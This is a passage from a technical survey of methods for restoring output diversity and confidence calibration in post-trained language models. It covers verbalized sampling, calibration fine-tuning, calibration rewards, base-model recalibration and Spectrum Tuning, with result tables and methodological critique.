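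On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as requesting one response at a time. Larger models gained more. Zhang and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through post-training on a poetry task. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model showed 67% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 24% without it.

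Part of the gain comes from asking for several responses at once. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. Probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%.

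A high diversity score also doesn't show that a model can keep producing new responses. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt, five at a time. If a model returned the same five unrelated stories in all six replies, 360 of the 435 possible pairs would still contain two different stories. The average distance would be 83% of the score for 30 unrelated stories, though the model had written only five. GPT-4o's nearly identical lists of draws show that such repetition can happen.

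The most direct evidence of a link to pretraining comes from a question about US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. However, RedPajama was chosen as a stand-in for Claude's training data, which is undisclosed. A model could also get a low divergence by basing its probabilities on the states' populations.

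### Independent draws from outside randomness

A model can turn a description of a distribution into independent draws if the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked Qwen3 models to convert it into a digit. The digits from models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test for uniformity.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) found that a model can also generate the randomness itself. In their method, the model is prompted to write a random string and then compute its answer from it, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes, dividing by the number of options and taking the remainder. Combining many slightly random characters can give a nearly fair result. If each character independently had an 80% chance of having an even code, the sum of 20 codes would be even 50.002% of the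 time.

On an uneven two-option target, this prompt cut GPT-4o's Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.117 to 0.0096. On a 70/30 target, a model that always chose the likelier option would score 0.117, and one that split its choices about 82/18 would score 0.0096. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.070 to 0.0015. So separate requests to a post-trained model can produce something close to independent draws, even though simply asking it to "pick one at random" usually fails.

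Software can also add randomness by varying the prompt. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the survey options and rephrased the questions between requests, the distance between their simulated respondents and the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the language a model reasoned in. At temperature 1, this gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

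### What may still be lost

These results conflict with the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". As evidence, they report that suppressing a model's written reasoning recovered no diversity on any task, but this supports only the narrower conclusion that switching off reasoning is not enough. They did not test prompts that request several answers or a random string, which can recover some variety without changing the weights. The weights still matter, because a user who makes an ordinary request still gets a narrow range of answers by default.

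Knowledge of simple distributions survives post-training, but models fail to sample from them in response to ordinary requests for single answers. Models do poorly on harder distributions even when they can give many draws in one reply. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 statistical distributions. Ten of the models failed on every distribution when each request produced one number, and the median pass rate was 7% when one reply contained all the numbers.

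Stating that a split is 70/30 is also much easier than retaining thousands of unusual plots, writing styles or minority arguments. A model could describe the popularity of literary genres accurately but no longer write well in the rare ones. With verbalized sampling, Tulu 3 still reached only 67% of the base model's diversity on poems. The rest could be lost, or could require a different prompt. The 67% also doesn't mean that the model can still write 67% of the base model's poems, because the new ones may be different.

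A more direct test would sample unusual stories from the base model and measure their probability under the post-trained model with a range of prompts. If some prompt made a story about as likely as it was under the base model, that would show the post-trained model had retained it. If the story stayed improbable under every prompt, that would suggest, but not prove, that the model had lost it, since further training might bring it back quickly.

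## Fine-tuning a post-trained model to restore calibration

Developers can directly correct a model's confidence using questions with known answers, since these show how often the model is right. Xiao and colleagues used 3,000 such questions in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They worked with released post-trained models because outsiders often cannot get the versions from before preference training.

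### Training on exam answers

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, which they think spreads from pairs of responses to multiple-choice options. Their remedy is to teach the model the subject matter, which greatly lowers its confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises its confidence in right ones.

Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), minimises −log π(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the question and *y* is the letter of the correct option. Despite its name, CFT is ordinary SFT on the answer letter, with no calibration term. It can still improve calibration because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule and penalises overconfidence whatever its cause. CFT's success is therefore not evidence that preference collapse caused the miscalibration.

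The second method, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the words of the question and adds a penalty for calibration error. In each round, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability and computes the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 65% of the questions in the 0.8–0.9 bin, the penalty pushes its top probability on those questions towards 0.65 and divides the remaining 0.35 among the other options. A weight λ, normally 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

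The 3,000 training questions came from MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The table gives results on 2,000 held-out questions from the same datasets, then on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam that was not in the training data.

| Model and measure | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, ECE | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
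| Tulu 3 8B, accuracy (%) | 62 / 78 | 62 / 78 | 64 / 80 | 83 / 80 |
| Vicuna 7B, ECE | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| Vicuna 7B, accuracy (%) | 43 / 52 | 43 / 52 | 45 / 62 | 60 / 60 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ECE | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| OLMo-2 7B, accuracy (%) | 62 / 66 | 62 / 66 | 66 / 71 | 85 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B, ECE | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |
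| Mistral 7B, accuracy (%) | 63 / 76 | 63 / 76 | 65 / 79 | 83 / 78 |

CFT reduced ECE for every model on both tests without lowering accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling matched CFT for Tulu 3 and beat it for Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues also measured classwise ECE, which covers the probability of every option and not just the chosen one. On held-out questions from the training datasets, temperature scaling did better than CFT on this measure for all four models.

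ARC-Challenge is a modest test of transfer because it is also a multiple-choice exam and covers some of the same subjects as OpenBookQA. The fine-tuned models kept their quality as assistants. On two sets of open-ended requests, judge models rated their responses about as highly as those of the original models.

The choice of models also affects how far the result generalizes. Xiao and colleagues picked models with poor calibration and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent. They call Vicuna an RLHF model, but the only training they describe for it is fine-tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations. If that is all the training it had, preference collapse can't explain its overconfidence.

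### The limit at high accuracy

Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can restore calibration without losing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate model whose ECE is zero, and call its accuracy *a*\*. Models below *a*\* are in the calibratable regime, where an ECE of zero is possible, and models above it are in the non-calibratable regime. If *a*\* is 60%, a model with 70% accuracy can't have an ECE of zero, because it would then be the target model.

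They also bound a model's average distance from the target model's probabilities, which they call target calibration error (TCE). For a model with accuracy *a*,

$$\mathrm{TCE}\ge C\,|a^*-a|,\qquad \text{classwise ECE}\le \mathrm{TCE}$$

where *C* is a positive constant of unknown size. The lower bound applies to TCE and not to ECE, so it doesn't say how much miscalibration a given gain in accuracy must cost.

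The limit follows from the definition, and how much it matters in practice depends on where *a*\* lies. The proofs assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could answer every question correctly with full confidence, which would put *a*\* at 100% and leave the non-calibratable regime empty. Even a model with 85% accuracy could give each chosen answer a probability of 0.85 and have an ECE of zero, so *a*\* would be at least 85%. The regimes therefore describe what a particular kind of training tends to produce, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies.

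In their experiments, the penalty at the recommended setting lowered accuracy for all four models but improved calibration for only one. Without the penalty, training on questions and answers gave Tulu 3 an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 0.088. With λ at 1, accuracy fell to 83% and ECE was 0.090. For OLMo-2 and Mistral, the penalty changed ECE by less than 0.002 and lowered accuracy by 3 and 8 points, respectively. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, while its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Raising λ to 1.8 reduced Tulu 3's ECE to 0.018 but also reduced its accuracy to 44%. With the penalty alone, ECE was almost zero and accuracy was 25%, the level of random guessing.

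RCFT's large accuracy gains also did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where its results were within about two points of CFT's. The models had apparently learned something specific to the three training datasets, so their remaining overconfidence may reflect narrow training as much as a general conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can instead train the confidence that a model states after an answer. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. The expected squared-error (Brier) penalty and the expected right-or-wrong reward are

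$$\text{Brier penalty: }\; p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

$$\text{Right-or-wrong reward: }\; p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

The penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on *q*, so a guess gets the same reward whether the model states a confidence of 0.5 or 0.99.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models for both correctness and calibration using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If it accurately reports its probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Because this rises with *p*, the model gains most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

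Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, so a model scores higher with a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns zero. In a toy task with mostly unpredictable outcomes, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its ECE and accuracy were both zero. Training on the Brier penalty alone caused a similar collapse on real questions.

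Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from many questions. They also tested the models on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
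| Qwen2.5-7B base | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Six other datasets | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Six other datasets | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was within one percentage point of RLVR's in all three cases. The reward mattered more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the prompt of the RLVR-trained Qwen2.5 model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

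RLCR gave Qwen2.5 a new skill rather than restoring a lost one, because the base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated on both tests. The OLMo-2 run is closer to a repair because it started from a post-trained model. However, measuring from its starting ECE of 0.79 exaggerates the gain, since the model matched the expected answer only 16% of the time before training. RLVR's ECE of 0.38 is a fairer comparison.

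An average error of about 0.2 on new datasets is still large. Models trained with RLCR also still stated high confidence in answers that contradict one another.

Damani and colleagues also tried to restore a model's calibration after RLVR, applying the Brier penalty only to its analysis and stated confidence. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that RLVR may have left a poor starting point, but this run also lacked RLCR's reward for correct answers. A separate classifier trained on the same RLVR model's outputs reached an AUROC of 0.66, so those outputs still contained information about which answers were right.

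SFT can also train a model to judge its own answers. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to maths problems, fine-tuned models on the correct ones, and taught them to label every solution as right or wrong. AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose for all six Llama 3 and Qwen3 models they tested. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell for only three. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.30.

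Another refinement is to train a model to estimate its confidence both before and after it reasons. Beforehand, it can estimate only how often it would solve such a problem, but afterwards it can judge a particular answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained the first estimate on the share of sampled answers that were right and the second on whether the given answer was right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on maths problems by 52.5% relative to the best method with a single estimate. The paper also reports the lowest ECE among the compared methods on GPQA and TriviaQA, which are outside the training domain.

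### Rewarding agreement between correct samples

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidence scores for responses with the same meaning. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains a model so that agreement among its samples indicates correctness, without using stated confidence.

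During training, the model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets an extra reward on top of the usual one for correctness. For a right answer, the extra reward is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the fraction that disagree. Suppose five answers are right, two give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. The extra reward is then 4/7 for each right answer, 6/7 for each of the two matching wrong answers, and 1 for the remaining wrong answer. Because wrong answers can get a larger extra reward than right ones, the correctness reward is necessary. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

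The study fine-tuned three post-trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs. It measured confidence by sampling 16 answers per question and calculating how concentrated their meanings were. The table shows average results across the three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
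|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.295 → 0.098 | 0.132 → 0.111 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.305 → 0.115 | 0.244 → 0.109 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.256 → 0.097 | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.78 |

Both measures improved on new datasets, although Llama's ECE there was already low and hardly changed. The gains also appeared with four other ways of computing confidence from samples. But all four datasets consist of questions with short factual answers, so long responses remain untested.

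Yu and colleagues also applied RLCR to the same models and got weaker results than Damani and colleagues had. Llama's ECE, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.173 originally, 0.163 after RLCR and 0.108 after CSR. AUROC was lower after RLCR than before for all three models. The RLCR figures use stated confidence while the others use agreement between samples, so these comparisons are not like for like. They still suggest that RLCR's success depends on the setting. Its best result came from questions where missing paragraphs gave the model a visible reason for doubt.

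### The base model as a reference

Researchers can use a well-calibrated base model to recalibrate its post-trained version without labelled questions or changing the weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*.

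The simplest version of this method, which fits one shared temperature to match the base model's probabilities, made models underconfident because those probabilities are a poor guide when the two models choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives option A a probability of 0.95 on a two-option question, and the base model gives it 0.40. Raising the temperature can only lower A's probability towards 0.50, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. Questions like this push the shared temperature too high for all the others. Post-training may also have improved the model's answer, in which case the base model's 0.40 understates A's chance of being right.

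Disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It cut the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086, using a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on a small set of labelled questions, reduced it to 0.097.

Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to three successive stages of one Llama-3.1-8B lineage, using medical exam questions. DACA reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for the SFT model, from 0.251 to 0.054 for the DPO model, and from 0.252 to 0.060 for the RLVR model. It worked almost equally well at each stage, even though DPO had added a good deal of overconfidence. On these questions, most of the damage was a change in the scale of the probabilities, which adjusting a single number could largely reverse.

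The reference model does not have to be the base model from which the post-trained model was built. On the same medical questions, using base models from three other developers reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The useful signal is therefore an estimate of how difficult the questions are, which another model can provide almost as well, rather than information specific to GPT-4o's pretraining.

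This estimate is biased because, when two models agree, their shared answer is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence alone implies. The fitted temperature may therefore be somewhat too high for those questions. The same temperature is also applied to the questions where the models disagree, which are probably harder, so it may be too low for them. The two errors may partly offset each other in the average.

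DACA needs unlabelled questions from each new subject, so its results don't show that one temperature transfers between subjects. A later method, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), uses the base model to align both final probabilities and how a prediction develops through the network's layers.

### Whether variety returns with calibration

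A model can become better calibrated on questions with one right answer without giving more varied good answers. If CFT lowers a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, its sampled answers will vary more, but only because it chooses the other options more often, and at most one of those is right. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether stories or advice became more varied. DACA applies its temperature only to the probabilities of the answer options, so the text that users receive stays the same.

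RLCR can leave a model repeating one answer with suitably low confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to suggest diagnoses from short patient descriptions and sampled three responses per case. On a diversity score where 1 means all three diagnoses differ, RLCR scored 0.50 and RLVR 0.62. On ambiguous HotpotQA questions, RLCR scored 0.62 and RLVR 0.59. The calibration reward had no consistent effect on diversity. Rewards for varied confidence scores, such as those in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), address the separate problem of a model's confidence scores clustering at values like 0.8 and 0.9.

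CSR could reduce useful variety. It concentrates right answers on one meaning and spreads out wrong ones, which suits questions with a single right answer, such as the name of a capital city. If the task were to name any mammal, "dog" and "whale" would both be right, but the reward would penalise them for differing. Even on single-answer questions, a rare right answer can receive a lower reward than a wrong one. By the end of training, the agreement term has a weight of 1.2, so a right answer that only one of the eight samples gives receives a reward of 1.0, while a wrong answer that no other sample shares receives 1.2.

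Puri and colleagues trained a model for both variety and calibration by having it list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty. On medical cases, each set of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from the RLCR model. But the first diagnosis was correct less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%. The three diagnoses always differed because the training required it. A user therefore sees the alternatives in one response, but a model could satisfy the reward by giving the same three diagnoses every time it sees the same case.

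## Fine-tuning a post-trained model to restore diversity and coverage

Developers can correct a model's confidence using only questions with known answers. Widening its range of answers requires a source of good answers that the model now rarely gives, because training has to make those answers more probable. Developers have used data from people, samples from the base model, and the post-trained model's own responses.

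### Many draws from one source

A simple way to counter mode collapse is to fine-tune a model on random choices, such as naming a random country in Asia. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), the forerunner of this approach, found that fine-tuning on samples from widely spread distributions helps. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so training on evenly spread examples pushes a collapsed model towards variety without an added reward for diversity.

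Sorensen and colleagues took up this idea in Spectrum Tuning, which uses far more data and fills each training sequence with many draws from a single source. The source might be one person's survey answers, a collection of haiku or a biased coin. Each sequence opens with a description of the task, followed by the draws in random order. If a draw needs context, such as a survey question, the context comes just before it. The loss covers only the draws and the marker that ends each one, so the model doesn't learn to write the descriptions or the context. About one sequence in five omits the description. In those sequences the loss also excludes the first draw, because nothing before it indicates what kind of text should follow.

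The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits, in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally common in the training data. The best forecast for heads is 50% before the first flip and 75% after eight heads in ten flips.

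Ablations, which rerun a method with one part changed, support this account. With the loss on only the first output, models gave about as many distinct valid answers from a description alone as with the full method (38 in 100 responses, compared with 37), but fewer when the prompt contained three examples and no description (33, compared with 42). The training data also mattered. Sorensen and colleagues ran the same procedure on 3,900 sequences made mostly from questions with one right answer, and the resulting models produced 13 distinct valid answers from a description, compared with 22 after training on an equal number of the varied sequences.

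The main experiments fine-tuned the base weights of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned models produced an average of 36.7 distinct valid answers per description, compared with 5.8 for the untouched base models and 11.7 for the released assistants. They still led in eight of nine comparisons when each model used its best temperature. Because the tuned models had never been through preference training, these results show that fine-tuning can make a base model follow descriptions and keep its variety, but not that it can restore variety already lost.

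### Starting from post-trained weights

Sorensen and colleagues tested recovery in one ablation by applying Spectrum Tuning to the released assistants, and averaged the results over the three model families. In the table, lower is better for the first three rows. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from target distributions such as survey results. The two losses measure how well a model predicts a source's next choice or piece of text from earlier ones, scaled so that Spectrum Tuning from base weights scores 1. The other rows count distinct valid answers in 100 responses. The last two columns give the share of the assistants' shortfall that the tuning removed, measured first against the untouched base models and then against the tuned ones.

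| Measure | Base, untouched | Assistant, untouched | Base, tuned | Assistant, tuned | Gap to base closed | Gap to tuned base closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 110% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice loss | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 108% | 95% |
| Free-text loss | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 83% | 83% |
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 | no gap | 87% |
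| Distinct valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 131% | 100% |
| Distinct valid answers, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 104% | 86% |

The tuned assistants did better than the untouched base models on every measure except free-text loss. This recovery took only about 19 updates to the weights, in a single pass through 38,800 sequences in batches of 2,048.

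The remaining 5% gap in free-text loss is larger than it looks. The tuned Gemma base model had an average loss of 164 on opinions written by individuals. A 5% higher loss would make the same text about 3,600 times less likely, although the difference per word would be small. Free text is also closer than multiple choice to the stories and advice where users most want variety.

The tuned assistants also did not return to the base distribution. Their divergence from the targets is lower than the base model's, so their probabilities must differ from the base model's on at least some prompts. The ablation shows that tuning brought the assistants close to chosen targets, which does not count as restoration under the stricter meanings of "restored".

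Sorensen and colleagues report one tuned assistant per model family and give only the combined result, which may hide differences between the families. Before tuning, the assistants' divergence averaged 0.26 for Gemma, 0.27 for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama, so Llama had much less to recover.

Borrowed embeddings also complicate the comparison with tuned base models. Spectrum Tuning marks off descriptions, inputs and outputs with two or three special tokens, for which base models have no trained embeddings. The researchers copied these embeddings from the assistants, even in runs that otherwise started from base weights. When they instead used the base model's embeddings for angle brackets, the three counts of distinct valid answers fell to 28, 30 and 33, below those of the tuned assistants. Multiple-choice loss rose to 1.43, although divergence improved slightly to 0.063. On most of these measures,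 the choice of a few embeddings mattered more than whether training started from the base model or the assistant, which limits what the ablation can show about the lasting effect of earlier training.

The gaps might also have narrowed with more training. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that 19 updates were too few. They found that smaller batches, which give more updates from the same data, improved several scores. With batches of 512, the number of distinct valid answers from a description rose from 36.7 to 44.8. Those runs started from base weights, so they don't show how much further a post-trained model would recover.

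The ablation also does not report whether the tuned assistants still behaved well in chat or refused harmful requests. Spectrum Tuning does not aim at chat ability, and the Gemma model tuned from base weights followed 41% of the checkable instructions in IFEval, compared with 81% for the released assistant. The method also trains the model to match whatever the description specifies and includes no training to refuse harmful requests. An assistant might keep more of its chat behavior and refusals through 19 updates.

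Spectrum Tuning replaces the usual turns of a chat with descriptions, inputs and outputs, and the tuned models' scores come from prompts in this format. A tuned assistant could therefore give varied answers in this format but still give its old, narrow answers to ordinary chat requests.

Sorensen and colleagues tested Gemma tuned from base weights on open-ended chat requests, with people judging whether each response was valid. On one set of 100 prompts, the tuned model gave more distinct valid responses than either the base model or the assistant. On another set it did no better than the base model, perhaps because many of those prompts included requirements, such as "in five words", that it often failed to meet.

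### Why fitting the data should fix diversity

Skobelev and colleagues explain why SFT can restore diversity without a special objective. Cross-entropy training reduces the KL divergence between the target distribution and the model's. They prove that the square root of this divergence bounds, up to a constant, the gap between the two distributions' collision probabilities (the chance that two independent samples are identical), so training lowers that bound too.

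Take two independent responses from the target *p*, or two from the model *q*. The collision probability *C* is the average, over such pairs, of a score that is 1 if the responses match and 0 if they don't. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between two distributions by no more than their total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Because the two responses are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single responses, and the factors of two cancel:

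$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le \mathrm{TV}(p\otimes p,\,q\otimes q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\otimes p\,\|\,q\otimes q)}=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here *p*⊗*p* is the distribution of pairs from the target. The proof also works if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact match, so it covers measures that count two similar programs or paragraphs as a partial collision.

The bound is often loose. For example, if people split evenly over four answers and a model gives those answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.12, so the bound on the difference between the collision probabilities is 0.35. The actual difference is 0.05, since the collision probabilities are 0.25 for people and 0.30 for the model.

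The bound is usually uninformative for long responses because divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens gives a total of 1, at which point the bound allows any collision probability from 0 to 1. The theory is therefore useful for a one-letter survey answer but not for a story, even when the model predicts each word of the story well.

With limited data, a fitted model can miss the target's diversity in either direction. If *b* is the average error in the model's probabilities over many repeated fits, the expected gap is

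$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

The variance measures how much the probabilities change from one fit to another, and it always pushes towards collapse. Suppose half of all fits to a fair coin give heads a probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.4. The average is right, but each fitted model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The squared error also pushes towards collapse. Only the last term can be negative, as it is when a model starts with its probability spread too widely.

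Skobelev and colleagues measured each term by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models trained from random weights were too varied with the smallest amount of training data and too repetitive with most larger amounts.

### Matching human survey answers and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four released assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to opinion surveys. The answers came from two American surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt lists a person's traits, such as age, sex and education, followed by a survey question and an instruction to reply with the letter of one answer.

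The collision ratio here compares the model with real respondents in the same demographic group, so a model with a ratio of 2 has half the respondents' effective number of answers. Each cell below gives the median ratio before fine-tuning, then the highest median after fine-tuning across the different amounts of data, then the median after fine-tuning on all the data.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
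|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 → 1.95 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.92 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 1.95 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 → 2.19 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 2.72 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 2.43 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 2.22 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.39 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.34 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.18 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.76 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.97 → 1.01 |

Three of the four assistants started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of human diversity on every survey. Fine-tuning on small datasets could first move a model further from human diversity. Qwen3.5-2B started at almost exactly the human level on the GSS, lost more than half of its effective number of answers early in fine-tuning, and then recovered. Variance between fits could explain this dip, but measuring that variance would require repeated runs on each amount of survey data.

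Each training example is one person's answer to one question, so 3,000 examples give about eight answers for each of the 376 GSS questions, spread over some 2,500 demographic groups. That is far too few to learn what each group thinks. From these examples, the models probably learned how divided people usually are, and they learned the actual opinions later, from more data. Their distance from people's answers generally kept falling as the number of examples grew into the millions. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data.

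Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had nearly the right amount of diversity, but its answers were at least 0.32 away from people's for a typical question and group. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to judge how closely a model's answers match people's.

The results also held for people whose answers the researchers had not used for training or validation, with median ratios between 1.03 and 1.08. But these people answered the same questions as those in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would give a human range of answers to a new question. Sorensen and colleagues used a harder test, with data sources absent from training.

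Skobelev and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems, fine-tuning the assistants on Python programs that people had submitted and an automatic judge had accepted. They compared programs by structure, ignoring names and layout. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models had median ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. The two Qwen models had ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, meaning they were more varied than people. Afterwards, all four ratios were between 0.91 and 1.01.

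The comparison counted any model program that parsed as Python, whereas the human programs were also correct, so some of the models' measured variety may come from mistakes. The share of model programs that parsed also changed, rising from 13% to 90% for one Qwen model.

Both experiments used human data as the target. Skobelev and colleagues use "base" to mean a released assistant before their fine-tuning, so they did not measure the diversity of models trained only to predict text. Their results show that SFT can bring an assistant's answers close to those of a chosen population on a given set of questions, but give no reason to expect that a model that has learned to answer surveys will write more varied stories.

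### When ordinary fine-tuning narrows a model

If training with cross-entropy makes a model's outputs about as varied as its training data, then fine-tuning on data with little variety should reduce diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models, some base and some already post-trained, on the GPT-written Alpaca dataset.

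They measured how many words and phrases a model's responses to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short instructions, overlap for Phi-4, a post-trained model, rose from 17.6 to 46.6, while a judge model's rating of its responses rose only from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5. Overlap rose for all six models on these instructions and for five of them on stories. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose overlap on stories started high because it tended to write out its reasoning before each story, even without a chat template.

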